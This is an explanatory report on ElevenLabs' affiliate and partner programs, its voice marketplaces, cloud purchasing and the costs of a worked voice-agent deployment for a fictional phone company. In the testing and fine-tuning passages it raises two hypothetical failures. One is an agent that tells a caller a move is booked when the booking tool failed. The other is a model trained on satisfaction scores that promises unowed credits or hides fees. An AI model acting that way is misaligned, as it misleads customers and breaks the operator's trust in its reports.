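Affiliates have little security. ElevenLabs can change the rates whenever it likes and end anyone's participation for any reason or none. Commissions stop once either side ends the arrangement, and on a plain reading of the terms, this includes commissions earned but not yet paid. An affiliate who quit in March could lose January's commissions. ElevenLabs can also remove anyone who brings in no paying customers for a year.

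Affiliates must also disclose, close to the link, that they may receive payment, and they may not make "derogatory or disparaging statements about ElevenLabs". A reviewer who finds the Pro plan overpriced could lose her commissions for saying so too bluntly, so praise that comes with an affiliate link is weaker evidence for anyone comparing voice tools.

The word "partner" is somewhat confusing because ElevenLabs' affiliate guide opens with "Welcome partner", while the affiliate terms forbid affiliates to present themselves as partners of the company. A freelancer therefore cannot use an affiliate link to claim the same standing as a firm in the Partner Program.

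### What the partners report

ElevenLabs promotes the program with three testimonials. Jan Michalski of Deloitte says voice AI helps clients automate customer service and give callers more consistent answers. Sarah Duffy of Slalom, a consultancy, says the platform is easy for her teams to learn. Alvaro Chavez, who founded and runs the software company Judini, says ElevenLabs gave the company "a new service line: production voice agents".

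None of the three gives a client count or a sum of money. Chavez comes closest to supporting the program's main promise, that a partner can build a business on it. Duffy's comment is about training, and a firm could make it before finishing any client project. Slalom and Judini do not appear to have published fuller accounts.

Deloitte has described its work as a partner, though mostly as a plan. Its Central European firm announced that it would build "blueprints", or reusable designs, for agents that handle common tasks such as customer support and debt collection, along with standard ways of connecting them to a company's systems. Once Deloitte has designed a collections agent for one bank, it can build the next bank's agent with less work. Michalski led generative AI for Deloitte in Central Europe at the time of the announcement. His title is now Global ElevenLabs Alliance Leader, which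 suggests that the arrangement has spread beyond the region.

Konecta, a customer service company based in Madrid, is building ElevenLabs' technology into its own platform, Kolibri. In July 2026, Konecta (2026) reported on a pilot with a restaurant brand. Over 35,000 calls at 50 locations, the voice agents took orders with 97% accuracy and cut the cost of managing orders by 35%. These figures come from a company with a product to sell. If every call had produced one order, about 1,050 orders would have been wrong. Restaurant staff also mishear orders, so a restaurant owner would need their error rate to judge whether the agents do better or worse.

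Konecta and TELUS Digital have another reason to become partners. Both supply customer service staff to other companies, and a good voice agent leaves less work for those staff. If a client replaces some of its call handlers with software, the firm that supplies them would rather install and run the software itself than lose the contract. ElevenLabs benefits too, because these firms already know what the client's customers call about.

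### What a small developer or a creator can get

A developer can build an agent on ElevenLabs' platform and charge a client for the work without joining any program. Partner Program membership could add a directory listing, a certificate, sales material and referral fees. It is uncertain whether a developer working alone can join. Judini's founder still runs the company, and Impressit joined the old program to serve mid-sized clients, so ElevenLabs has not limited itself to global consultancies. But both partners are firms, and the program is meant to reach enterprises.

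A developer with smaller clients may be better off in the affiliate program. If she builds an agent to answer the phone at a dental practice, and the practice subscribes through her link and pays ElevenLabs $100 a month, she earns $264 in commission over the first year. If she also charges the practice $150 a month to maintain the agent, she earns another $1,800 a year for as long as the practice keeps her on, so most of her income comes from maintenance.

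She should let the practice open its own account. If she subscribes in her own name and bills the practice, the purchase counts as a self-referral and earns no commission. She would also owe ElevenLabs for the usage if the practice stopped paying her.

Affiliates earn nothing on enterprise plans, so she would get no commission if the dentist introduced her to a chain of 200 practices and the chain bought one. The Partner Program is meant for sales of this kind, but she would need to join and register the chain before it contacts ElevenLabs. Under the old program, partners had no right to a fee for an introduction without a signed agreement, and it would be unwise to assume that this has changed.

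Creators have less to gain from the Partner Program. In music and media, ElevenLabs is looking for companies that make creative software, such as the audio workstations musicians use to record and edit, rather than for the musicians themselves. The affiliate link is a more realistic option for a narrator or video maker. In ElevenLabs' example, an affiliate earns $580.80 if ten people take the $22-a-month Creator plan and stay for a year. A narrator can also license her voice for pay through a voice marketplace, without joining either program.

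## The Marketplace and ElevenLabs' older marketplaces for voices

Several details of the Marketplace are unconfirmed: what it lists, who may sell or buy there, whether it has opened, how ElevenLabs reviews listings, how customers install purchases, who bills them, and what share of the price ElevenLabs keeps. People can already earn money from their voices through ElevenLabs' older services, and large companies can buy its technology through their cloud providers, but both are separate from the Marketplace.

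### What the announcement establishes

ElevenLabs presents the Marketplace as something for enterprises. Writing about the Summit as a whole, Murphy says the new products should help businesses "find new ways to generate revenue". A store where firms sell voice agents would fit that description, but so would the Partner Program's referral fees. On the program's website, ElevenLabs offers partners the use of other companies' cloud marketplaces but does not mention its own Marketplace. No firm appears to have announced a product for sale on the Marketplace by the end of November.

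Several ElevenLabs services are called marketplaces, which adds to the confusion. ElevenLabs' November 2025 press release about the Iconic Marketplace, a service for licensing famous voices, shortened the name to "the Marketplace". Stripe, which processes ElevenLabs' payments, uses "marketplace" in *Behind the scenes* for the service through which voice actors license their voices. ElevenLabs also has a Music Marketplace. Anyone searching for the new Marketplace's terms could easily mistake an older service's terms for the new ones.

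| Channel | What customers get | Who can earn | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Announced; opening unconfirmed |
| Voice Library | Cloned voices, mostly of people who aren't famous | People who share a clone of their own voice | Open |
| Iconic Marketplace | Famous voices, on request | Verified performers and rights holders | Launched November 2025 |
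| Music Marketplace | AI-generated music | ElevenLabs users who share tracks | Launched 2026 |
| Cloud marketplaces | ElevenLabs' services, or a partner's product built on them | ElevenLabs and the firms that list products | Open |

### Adding a voice to the Voice Library

The Voice Library is a catalogue of voices that ElevenLabs' customers can use in their own recordings and agents. A contributor provides recordings once, and the software can then speak any text in that voice. ElevenLabs pays the contributor according to how much paying customers use the voice.

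The contributor first makes a Professional Voice Clone, a model trained on recordings of one person. This requires the Creator plan, which costs $22 a month. *Payouts*, part of ElevenLabs' current documentation, recommends about two hours of clear speech in a consistent tone, without music or background noise. A Japanese guide from ElevenLabs gives a minimum of 30 minutes.

The contributor then has to read a short text aloud within a time limit so that ElevenLabs can check the voice against the recordings. This should catch anyone who uploaded recordings of someone else. Training usually takes a few hours. The contributor can then share the clone, and once ElevenLabs' staff have briefly reviewed it, other users can find it and generate audio with it. Tags for accent, age and tone help them search.

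Before sharing a voice, the contributor chooses a notice period, which is how long the voice stays available after they decide to withdraw it. The options run from immediate removal to two years. For example, a publisher might use a narrator's voice for the first three books of a series. If the narrator had chosen immediate removal, she could withdraw her voice before the fourth, and the publisher would have to change narrators. With two years' notice, the publisher could probably finish the series.

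The notice period also sets the contributor's default rate of pay, and presumably a longer one pays more because it is worth more to customers. But if the narrator regrets sharing her voice, customers could keep making new recordings with it for two years. She can turn on live moderation, which keeps the voice out of certain kinds of restricted or sensitive content, but she doesn't approve each script.

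ElevenLabs also has a safeguard against people copying a voice to avoid paying for it. When someone uploads samples for a quick clone, its software can compare them with protected voices. If the samples match a voice in the Voice Library, ElevenLabs gives the developer that voice's identifier so the developer can add the original instead. This protects the narrator's income as well as her identity, because she can earn from the library voice but not from an unauthorized copy.

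### What a voice earns

The narrator earns money only when paying customers use her voice, so she gets nothing if a student on a free plan generates a ten-minute story with it. Her balance updates through the day, and ElevenLabs pays it out through Stripe every six to eight days once it passes $10, or a higher minimum in some countries. If ElevenLabs rates her voice as studio quality, she can also make it available in ElevenReader, the company's app for listening to books and articles. ElevenLabs reports those earnings separately.

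The current rate is unconfirmed, so contributors can't predict what an hour of generated audio will earn them. According to the Japanese guide, contributors can change their price, but how far they can depart from the default is also unconfirmed.

The deductions are clearer. ElevenLabs has to withhold American tax from contributors outside the United States, but only on what they earn from American customers. The default is 30%, and a tax treaty may reduce it. Suppose the narrator's country has no such treaty, and her voice earns $100 in its first month, $60 of it from American customers. She would receive $82:

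$100 − ($60 × 0.30) = $82

After paying $22 for the Creator plan, she would have $60 left, before any tax at home and without counting her time. She should need to pay for the plan only once, because the current rules let a contributor cancel and still get paid. An older ElevenLabs help article, *What are Voice Actor Payouts?*, made payment conditional on an active subscription, so a narrator who reads only that article might keep paying for a plan she no longer needs.

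Where she lives also matters, because Stripe's payout service covers only about 60 countries and territories. Brazil and Ukraine are not among them, although ElevenLabs counts both governments as customers. A narrator in Kyiv could spend two hours recording and then find that she can't be paid through Stripe.

All the published totals come from the company. Publishers Weekly's *PW Studio Spotlight on ElevenLabs* (2025) gives more than $1 million for the Voice Library's first year. Novyny.LIVE's *Some AI voice "donors" receive up to USD 10,000 per month*, a Ukrainian report based on ElevenLabs' blog, gives a total of more than $5 million when the library had over 5,000 voices. Speech Technology's *ElevenLabs Partners with Iconic Hollywood Actors* reports that by November 2025 the library had more than 10,000 voices and the total had passed $11 million.

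Dividing the totals by the number of voices gives average earnings per voice, since the library began, of about $1,000 at the earlier date and $1,100 at the later one. If the best-paid contributors made $10,000 in a month, one of them could earn as much in that month as ten average voices had earned in total. Most contributors have therefore probably earned well below the average. The calculation is rough, since some voices had only just been added and others may not belong to paid contributors.

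A newcomer in late 2026 faces more competition. ElevenLabs now advertises more than 17,500 voices on its homepage. Demand has also grown, but it is hard to tell whether it has kept up with supply, because the company has not regularly updated the total it has paid to voice creators. Music Business Worldwide's *Having paid $11m to voice creators to date, ElevenLabs launches Music*, published in 2026, still gives $11 million. A narrator who has an uncommon accent or speaks a language that few contributors cover may have a better chance than another American baritone.

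Even the $11 million, which took more than one year to accumulate, is less than 4% of ElevenLabs' annual revenue rate of about $330 million at the end of 2025. This suggests that paying contributors is a minor cost for the company. It doesn't show their share of the sales they helped make, because much of the revenue has nothing to do with contributed voices.

Voice agents could change this. Companies that use a library voice in an agent pay a Voice Library surcharge, which ElevenLabs recently began recording separately for each voice. Whether contributors receive any of the surcharge is unconfirmed. If they do, a narrator whose voice a large airline uses for its phone agent could earn more from that one customer than from many audiobooks.

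### Famous voices, by request

The Iconic Marketplace is for voices that people already recognize. It opened in November 2025 with the voices of Michael Caine and more than 25 others, including Maya Angelou, Alan Turing, Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel, according to ElevenLabs' *Announcing Partnership with Sir Michael Caine to Newly Launched Iconic Marketplace*. Several of these people are dead, so whoever holds the rights to their voices has to give permission.

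A company that wants to use a voice requests access for a particular project. ElevenLabs acts as the intermediary between the company and the rights holder and handles the license, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices*. A watchmaker that wants Caine's voice for an advertisement, for example, needs approval before using it. A listener who only wants to hear an article in Caine's voice can use ElevenReader.

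Approving each project gives performers much more control than the Voice Library does. Caine can turn down the watchmaker, while a library contributor may never learn which companies have used her voice. A famous performer also has more to lose, since listeners may take an advertisement as a personal endorsement. The license lets the watchmaker use the voice, but it doesn't remove any legal duty to tell listeners it's synthetic.

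ElevenLabs describes the service as "performer-first" and says that its role as intermediary ensures fair pay. The claim about pay is hard to assess because the license fees and the share that ElevenLabs keeps are unconfirmed. The service is also closed to most working actors, because only verified performers and rights holders are eligible and the catalogue consists of well-known voices. An audiobook narrator, for example, would have to use the Voice Library instead.

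The Music Marketplace lets ElevenLabs users make money from tracks they have generated with its software. Patrick Jordan-Patrikios, a songwriter and producer who has worked with Sia and Britney Spears, was among the first to share music there. He told Music Business Worldwide that it gives people making music in their bedrooms access to a global market. It may do so, but that access doesn't guarantee income, and he was speaking at the launch, before anyone could know how well the tracks would sell.

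### Buying through a cloud account

ElevenLabs sells its services on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's cloud marketplace, through private offers, which are prices and terms negotiated with one customer. Radio World's *ElevenLabs Expands Enterprise Footprint Via Google Cloud* reports that ElevenLabs also has a listing on Google's cloud marketplace and that its agreement with Google has been extended for multiple years.

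Large buyers like this arrangement partly because it saves paperwork. A hotel group that already pays Amazon every month for computing doesn't have to set up payments to another supplier, which can take weeks in a big organization. The group may still want its own security review, since callers' words will still pass through ElevenLabs' software.

The bigger attraction is often money that the buyer has already promised to spend. Cloud providers give discounts to customers who commit to a certain amount, and a customer that uses less may still owe the difference. Purchases of ElevenLabs' services can count toward an AWS commitment. Suppose the hotel group has committed to $1,000,000 for the year but will use only $900,000 of Amazon's services. It also wants $60,000 of usage from ElevenLabs. If it buys directly from ElevenLabs, it pays both amounts in full:

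$1,000,000 + $60,000 = $1,060,000

If the hotel group buys through AWS and the whole purchase counts, the $60,000 comes out of the $100,000 it would otherwise have wasted, and its total spending for the year stays at $1,000,000. This works only for a customer with unused commitment. If the group were already going to spend the full million on Amazon's services, it would pay for ElevenLabs on top, and the only benefit of buying through AWS would be convenience.

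Firms that build on ElevenLabs can sell through cloud marketplaces too. On AWS Marketplace, an integrator called zeb sells a voice agent for Amazon Connect, Amazon's call center software. The agent speaks in ElevenLabs' voices, which can include a clone of the client's spokesperson's voice, and adds a summary of each call to the client's customer records. LiveUCX sells a similar product there, but its clients pay ElevenLabs separately.

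If the hotel group bought LiveUCX's agent through AWS but paid ElevenLabs directly for the usage, that $60,000 would not appear on the AWS invoice or reduce the group's AWS commitment. The group could try to arrange a private offer with ElevenLabs for the usage. It is unconfirmed whether zeb's price includes ElevenLabs usage, so a buyer should ask which costs the invoice will cover before assuming that the agent is effectively free.

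### How another company sells agents

HighLevel, which makes sales and marketing software for agencies and their clients, already has a marketplace for ready-made voice and chat agents. Its procedures show what a developer would need to know before listing anything on the Marketplace, though they don't indicate how ElevenLabs will run it.

Agency owners and administrators can offer an agent they have built by choosing "Sell this agent on Marketplace", according to HighLevel's *Marketplace Conversation AI and Voice AI templates*. The seller describes the agent's purpose, sets the price and provides support details. The listing appears once HighLevel has reviewed and approved it. Level Up Pipeline's *Conversation AI and Voice AI templates on the Marketplace*, apparently a rebranded copy of HighLevel's guide, sets out these steps.

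The buyer gets a template that contains more than instructions for an LLM. An agent that books dental appointments needs a calendar, fields for the patient's details and a workflow that sends the confirmation. HighLevel's package can include all of these, so the buyer doesn't have to rebuild them. But HighLevel warns in *How to use the AI Agent Marketplace Templates for Conversation AI* that changing certain identifiers after installation may break the connections between the parts. If a dental practice renames a field that the agent relies on, the agent might stop recording patients' phone numbers. The practice would probably complain to the developer, who should allow for this support in the price.

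Buyers can see ratings and the number of installations, and they can try a chat agent before installing it. Trying an agent is a much better test than reading its description, although a typed chat can't show how it handles a bad phone line or a caller who interrupts. Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments, also gives each agent in its marketplace a page describing its roles and skills, and uses badges for responsible AI. A badge might reassure a cautious buyer, but it doesn't replace hearing the agent handle the buyer's own calls.

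It is unconfirmed whether the Marketplace has a review, a trial or a package to install. HighLevel's share of each sale is also unconfirmed, so its marketplace can't serve as a benchmark for ElevenLabs' commission. On a $500 agent, a 10% commission would leave the developer $450, and a 30% commission would leave her $350. If each sale brought two hours of support calls, $350 might not be worth her while.

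### Developers and creators

ElevenLabs' more established marketplaces pay creators. Narrators can share their voices in the Voice Library, well-known performers can license theirs through the Iconic Marketplace, and people who generate music can sell it through the Music Marketplace. None of these pays developers for building agents, though a developer could earn money as a voice contributor by sharing her own voice in the Voice Library.

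Developers can earn through cloud marketplaces if they have a product to sell and customers who buy that way. A single dental practice is unlikely to have an AWS spending commitment to use up, so a developer who serves small practices would gain little from a listing and would do better to sell to them directly. A chain of 200 practices might well prefer to buy through its cloud account, which could make a listing worthwhile.

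The Marketplace might eventually give the same developer a simpler way to reach customers, but there is no confirmation that developers or creators will be paid through it. She shouldn't wait for it to open before selling her agent. If it opens to her, she should find out whether she can keep selling the agent elsewhere and who would hold the contract with the customer, she or ElevenLabs. The contract matters because she will find it hard to sell maintenance to a practice she can't contact.

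## How a partner sells, builds and runs an ElevenLabs agent

Fernhill, a fictional phone company, sells mobile and broadband plans and gets 10,000 support calls a month, averaging four minutes each. It hires an integrator to put a voice agent on its support line. The ElevenLabs product features and prices below are real.

### From the sale to a working agent

The integrator and Fernhill first decide which calls the agent should take. Good candidates are common requests that follow fixed rules and where a mistake would do little harm. Moving a broadband connection to a new address qualifies, but a widow who wants to close her husband's account should probably reach a person.

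A demonstration helps the sale and costs very little. Creating an agent is free, according to ElevenLabs' *How much does ElevenAgents cost?*, and the free plan includes 15 minutes of calls a month. The integrator can let Fernhill's managers talk to a rough version before they sign anything. If the integrator wants a referral fee, it should register Fernhill as a prospective customer before the demonstration.

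The basic setup is quick. DevTools Review's tutorial *Build a Voice Agent with Claude Code and ElevenLabs (2026)* starts from a blank template. The developer writes a first message and a system prompt (the LLM's standing instructions), picks a voice and an LLM, and presses a button to talk to the agent in a browser. Fernhill's first message might also tell callers that they are talking to software, which the law in some places requires.

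Fernhill already has written rules for moving a customer's service. The integrator can upload these, and ElevenAgents drafts a Procedure from them for someone to check and correct. A Procedure contains the instructions for one task and a trigger that determines when they apply, so the agent doesn't need every rule in its system prompt. Price lists and help pages go into a knowledge base, which the agent searches during the call. For steps that must happen in order, such as confirming a caller's identity before discussing the account, the integrator can draw a branching path with the visual editor in ElevenLabs' *Workflows*.

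The written rules may not match what staff do. If Fernhill's manual requires ten days' notice of a move but staff have accepted five for years, the agent will turn away customers whom staff would have helped. The integrator can find this out only by talking to the people who answer the phones.

The agent also needs tools, which are commands the LLM can use to get information or change something in another system. Fernhill's agent needs one to look up an account, one to check whether an address has a broadband line, and one to book the transfer. Connecting them probably takes most of the integrator's time, because Fernhill's systems have quirks. For example, the billing system stores "Flat 2, 14 Mill Lane" as "14/2". ElevenAgents includes an assistant called Architect that can write and improve prompts, but it won't have details like this about Fernhill's systems.

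### One turn of a call

A Fernhill customer named Omar rings the support line. After the agent confirms his identity, he says, "I'm moving on the fourteenth to, um, 6 Mill Lane. Can I keep my broadband?"

The speech-to-text model transcribes him as he speaks. Scribe v2 Realtime does this with a delay of about 150 milliseconds, according to Limebear in the ElevenLabs article *Interaction models*. Its successor, Scribe v3 Live, is also available in ElevenAgents. Through the API, developers can give Scribe v3 Live up to 10,000 expected terms, enough for Fernhill's plan names and many local streets. If the model wrongly transcribes his street as "Hill Lane", the agent will check the wrong address.

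Meanwhile, the turn-taking model estimates whether Omar has finished. It uses his words as well as his silences, because an agent that relied on silence alone might start talking after "um". The words help it recognise that "to, um" is incomplete and that "Can I keep my broadband?" is a question. The integrator can make the agent eager, normal or patient. An eager agent would sometimes cut Omar off, while a patient one would sometimes leave him wondering whether the line had gone dead. ElevenLabs' *Conversation flow* recommends the patient setting for addresses and phone numbers, and a workflow can switch to it for a single step.

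The LLM then receives Omar's words along with the earlier conversation, the system prompt and any relevant passages from Fernhill's documents. It can write a reply or use a tool, and here it should use a tool to check whether 6 Mill Lane has a line. The worst likely mistake is to tell Omar yes without checking, because he may rely on that answer and cancel his old connection.

If the reply is slow, the agent can fill the gap with a short phrase. This feature is off by default, and ElevenLabs suggests a three-second delay for those who turn it on. The integrator should change the default phrase, "Hhmmmm...yeah", because it sounds like a yes after a question such as "Can I keep my broadband?"

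The text-to-speech model starts generating speech once the LLM has produced enough words and a comma, so Omar hears the beginning of the answer while the LLM is still writing the end. Eleven v4 Turbo is the fast version of the voice model that *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) announced in September, and it adds a delay of about 100 milliseconds. If the LLM took 400 milliseconds to start its reply, the three delays would add up to 650 milliseconds, plus the time the turn-taking model took to detect that Omar had finished speaking.

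The integrator could replace this chain with Eleven Realtime, for which ElevenLabs manages the speech models and the LLM. ElevenLabs gives a delay of 620 milliseconds before the Mini version starts speaking and 570 for Max on its price list, but calls Mini the fastest in its release notes. The two statements may refer to different tests, so the integrator should time both versions on Fernhill's calls.

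Omar may also interrupt the agent. If he says "sorry, the sixteenth" while it is talking, it should stop and use the new date. The integrator can set it to ignore an "mm-hmm". A television or a child in the room is harder to deal with, because the software may transcribe those voices as Omar's. ElevenAgents can detect a second voice and ask the caller to move somewhere quieter, but only on an Enterprise plan.

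### Testing and live calls

Before Fernhill's customers call the agent, the integrator can run simulated conversations to check whether the LLM uses the right tool. ElevenLabs also lets developers simulate a tool failure. If the booking system is down, the agent should tell Omar that it couldn't book the move and offer to connect him to a person. A badly instructed agent might tell him that everything is arranged, and he wouldn't find out until moving day that nothing was booked.

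The integrator would do well to start with a small share of real calls and give the agent a way to transfer callers to staff. It should also check the time limit, because ElevenAgents ends a conversation after ten minutes by default and a caller with a complicated move could easily need longer. The integrator can extend the limit to two hours.

Once the agent is live, ElevenAgents can alert the integrator through Slack or the on-call service PagerDuty when tools fail or error rates rise. A wrong answer doesn't cause a technical error, so it won't trigger these alerts. An LLM can score finished conversations, but if the transcript says "Hill Lane", it can't detect that Omar said "Mill Lane". Somebody needs to listen to a sample of recordings and compare them with what the agent did.

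Agents can also change when nobody at Fernhill has touched them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the default LLM for new agents until autumn 2026. On November 15, ElevenLabs began moving agents that used it to Gemini 3.5 Flash, ahead of the old model's removal on November 30. Agents kept running, but a new LLM can respond differently to the same instruction, so the integrator would need to repeat its tests. This kind of work is a good reason for Fernhill to pay a monthly fee after the agent is finished.

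### What the Summit features would add

In early December, Interaction Engine was in preview and Memory, Routines and fine-tuning were still planned. None had a confirmed release. An integrator can already build a rough version of each, so the value of ElevenLabs' versions depends on how much work they save and how reliable they are.

With Interaction Engine, a cheap model might greet Omar and take his date, and an expensive one might work out what happens to his contract. At present the integrator has to set this up by hand. ElevenLabs' *Optimizing LLM costs* suggests giving simple questions to an agent with a cheap LLM, which transfers the caller to a more capable agent when necessary. Automatic selection would save the integrator from predicting where every call gets difficult, but it would fail when a hard question sounds easy. For example, the answer to "Can I keep my broadband?" may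 depend on the new address, the contract and an unpaid bill.

Memory would give the agent a structured record of what a customer said in earlier calls. In Murphy's example, a phone subscriber mentions in March that he is moving, and when he calls in April, the agent asks whether he wants to transfer his service to the new address. Fernhill's customer database would remain the main record, and Memory would hold details that have no field there, such as a preference for calls after 5 p.m. Developers can already add memory from another supplier. Mem0's *ElevenLabs* is a guide to one such product.

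If the agent misheard Omar's street in March, Memory could preserve the mistake, and the agent could confidently offer him the wrong address in April instead of asking again. Plans also change, so the agent should ask Omar whether he is still moving before it acts. ElevenLabs intends Memory for customers whose identity the agent has confirmed. Confirmation matters because a phone number alone doesn't show which member of a household is calling, and Omar may not have told the others that he is leaving.

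Routines would handle the work around a call. After Omar's call, a Routine could write the new address to the database, email him a confirmation and call him the day after the move. The integrator can already do much of this with its own code, because ElevenAgents can send the results of a finished call to another system. Routines would mostly save the integrator from writing and maintaining that code. A likely failure is a job that stops halfway. If the Routine cancels the old connection and then can't book the new one, Omar has no broadband at either address, so the integrator should put the booking first and have the Routine stop if the booking fails.

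ElevenAI's only reported link to this work is having an agent draft emails from meeting notes. That would help Fernhill's staff but is not used to answer Omar. It is unconfirmed whether the integrator can sell ElevenAI to Fernhill or set it up for them.

Fine-tuning would use data from Fernhill's calls. Fernhill would choose a measure to improve, such as customer satisfaction, and ElevenLabs' researchers would help with the training. Fernhill could already train a model elsewhere and connect it to ElevenAgents, but few phone companies have the staff to do so.

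A model trained on satisfaction scores could learn to promise credits that Fernhill doesn't owe or to avoid mentioning a cancellation fee, because customers give high scores to agents that agree with them. Customers who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Fernhill should keep some calls out of the training data and check the new model on them for accuracy as well as satisfaction.

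### What 10,000 calls cost

Fernhill's calls add up to 40,000 minutes a month. In late November, ElevenLabs charged $990 a month for its Business plan, which included 12,375 minutes of calls, and $0.08 for each additional minute. Fernhill would need 27,625 more:

$990 + (27,625 × $0.08) = $3,200

The LLM costs extra. ElevenLabs passes on other companies' published LLM prices without a markup, so the amount depends on the model. For Eleven Realtime, ElevenLabs estimates that once LLM charges come out of the same $990, the plan will cover about 11,794 minutes with Mini or 9,714 with Max. That works out to about $0.084 and $0.102 a minute, of which the LLM accounts for about $0.004 and $0.022.

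| Monthly cost of 40,000 minutes | Realtime v1 Mini | Realtime v1 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, including the plan | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| LLM | about $160 | about $880 |
| Total | about $3,360 | about $4,080 |
| Average per call | about $0.34 | about $0.41 |

Long instructions would raise the LLM charge, because the LLM processes them again on every turn. LLM makers charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. A 3,000-token prompt in a twelve-turn call uses 36,000 input tokens. At Max's rate of $1.80 per million, that is about 6.5 cents a call, or $650 a month for Fernhill, before any discount for repeated text. This is a reason to put rules in Procedures that load only when the agent needs them.

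Other charges could raise the total. Lucido-Balestrieri, writing for the phone software company CloudTalk, notes that the plans don't include a telephone provider. A voice from the Voice Library may carry a surcharge, and the LLMs that check or score conversations cost extra. The Business plan covers up to 40 calls at once. Fernhill would normally have far fewer, but if a network fault led 100 people to call at the same time, the 60 calls above the limit would each cost $0.16 a minute.

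Some terms lower Fernhill's costs. ElevenLabs charges 95% less for silences longer than ten seconds, and paying annually reduces the Business plan to $825 a month. Larger customers can negotiate. The integrator's own fee may matter more than these savings. At $3,000 a month, as in the earlier hotel example, it would cost nearly as much as the calls.

Interaction Engine could reduce the LLM charge. Suppose a turn costs 1 unit with a cheap model and 10 with an expensive one, and the cheap model can take 80% of turns:

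(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8

The average falls from 10 units to 2.8, a saving of 72%. If Fernhill were paying $880 a month for the expensive LLM, it would save about $634. But its total bill would fall by only 16%, from $4,080 to about $3,446, because most of the bill is for calls rather than the LLM.

The real saving would probably be smaller. If the cheap model had to process every turn first to judge its difficulty, hard turns would cost 11 units instead of 10, raising the average to 3. Switching models can also lose the discount for repeated text, since the second model may not have processed the conversation before. A saving of $634 over 10,000 calls is about six cents a call. If a misjudged question led to a mistaken move that a $24-an-hour employee spent 20 minutes fixing, the $8 cost would cancel the saving on more than 120 calls.

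### What deployments have achieved

Phone companies use ElevenAgents. ElevenLabs names Deutsche Telekom and the Dutch company KPN among its customers, and reported in September that four of the world's ten largest telecoms companies used its technology in daily operations. The integrator can cite these customers to reassure Fernhill that the platform can handle the work, but the names don't show how many callers got what they needed.

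Konecta's restaurant pilot cut costs by 35%, presumably compared with the restaurants' previous arrangements, and the agents were 97% accurate. That accuracy is a poor guide to what Fernhill can expect, because taking an order from a fixed menu is easier than moving someone's broadband.

ElevenLabs found that voice agents resolve issues 31% faster than chat agents, but Fernhill's customers currently talk to people on the phone, so Fernhill needs to know how the agent compares with its phone staff. Fyxer's trial of ElevenLabs' transcription did have a suitable comparison group, but it measured how many customers bought a notetaker.

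All of these figures come from ElevenLabs or from companies that sell or use its products. More recently, ElevenLabs linked agents that callers can interrupt to shorter calls and higher satisfaction, according to *AI agent orchestration gets a voice with IBM and ElevenLabs* (Anthony, 2026), a report from an Amazon conference in December. This is plausible, since a caller who can interrupt doesn't have to listen to all of an irrelevant answer. But a call can also be short because the agent quickly gave a wrong answer, and the customer then has to call back.

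Fernhill could get better evidence from its own calls by randomly sending 1,000 callers to the agent and 1,000 to staff, then counting how many in each group call again about the same problem within a week. If 20% of the staff's callers and 26% of the agent's called back, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. At 10,000 calls a month, it would mean 600 more repeat calls each month, which Fernhill could weigh against what it saved on staff.

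### Who depends on whom

Fernhill depends on the integrator, which knows why each instruction is there and how the tools connect to the billing system. Fernhill can reduce this dependence by holding the ElevenLabs account in its own name and asking for copies of the tests and the code. Developers can store an agent's configuration as files, so another integrator could take over without starting from scratch.

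The integrator depends on ElevenLabs, which sets the prices and competes with it for some of the work. Tools such as Architect reduce the hours the integrator can charge for, and Memory and Routines would reduce them further. The integrator's safest work is probably what ElevenLabs can't easily automate, such as connecting an old billing system or persuading Fernhill's managers to agree on a refund policy.

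ElevenLabs in turn depends on the companies that make LLMs. In July, Dina described its problem as how to survive "the companies whose models it pays to use". OpenAI shut down two older models on October 23 and scheduled the closure of the GPT-5 family for December 11, so ElevenLabs had to move its customers' agents to newer models. OpenAI also competes for the same work. Its *GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini* describes a model of the same name that takes in and returns speech, uses tools and can connect to business phone systems.

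An LLM maker could compete for more revenue by selling the voice as well. If Fernhill used an OpenAI model that cost as much per minute as Max's LLM, OpenAI would receive about $880 a month and ElevenLabs $3,200.

ElevenLabs answers that it has an advantage because it owns "the full stack". It says it builds the speech models and the platform together, so customers get improvements immediately and its researchers learn from customers' calls what to fix next. An executive at T. Rowe Price, which co-led the September tender offer, made the same argument, though the firm is an investor and benefits if others believe it.

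The phrase overstates what ElevenLabs owns. Its customers mostly choose LLMs from other companies. Anthony reports that Kramer, ElevenLabs' chief revenue officer, acknowledged at the December conference that IBM supplies knowledge of a client's policies and systems that ElevenLabs' layer can't provide on its own. ElevenLabs owns the speech, the timing and the platform, which are valuable, but much of what determines whether Omar gets the right answer lies outside them.

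ElevenLabs is nevertheless well protected against losing any one supplier. *Models*, its guide to choosing an LLM, lists models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and an agent can switch to a backup if its main LLM fails. ElevenLabs also runs one model from Nvidia and four from Chinese companies on servers it manages, and those developers don't receive the callers' data. If OpenAI cut off access, Fernhill's agent could keep answering, although the integrator would have to check how well the replacement model followed the agent's instructions. Some clients may refuse to use Chinese models.

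This is much weaker protection against an LLM maker that sells the whole service. If OpenAI's voices and timing became as good as ElevenLabs', OpenAI could lower the price of the voice and still earn money from the LLM. ElevenLabs earns nothing on other companies' LLMs, because it passes on their charges without a markup. Its advantage would then rest on its phone connections, its testing tools and the partners who know how to use them. Fine-tuning could help too, because a model trained on Fernhill's calls and run by ElevenLabs would be hard to replace. But that would reduce ElevenLabs' dependence on LLM makers partly by making Fernhill more dependent on ElevenLabs.

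This competition threatens the integrator less. If Fernhill wanted to move to OpenAI, someone would have to rebuild the workflows, reconnect the tools and repeat the tests. The integrator could charge for all of this work, even if its ElevenLabs certificate no longer helped it win the contract.

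## Rules on recording meetings and using synthetic voices

The company that records a meeting or puts a voice agent on its phone line has most of the legal duties, and ElevenLabs' terms add further duties. ElevenLabs has to mark its synthetic audio in the European Union. A partner's duties depend on whether it only builds an agent, sells one under its own name or places the calls.

| Rule | ElevenLabs | Partner that builds | Company that uses the product |
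|---|---|---|---|
| US consent to recording | At risk if it can use the recordings for itself | Same risk, if it receives recordings | Needs one participant's consent or everyone's, depending on the state |
| EU data protection | Follows the client's instructions; answers for any use of its own | Usually the same | Main responsibility |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | For agents it sells under its own name | For agents it sells under its own name | Possibly; ElevenLabs' terms require it anyway |
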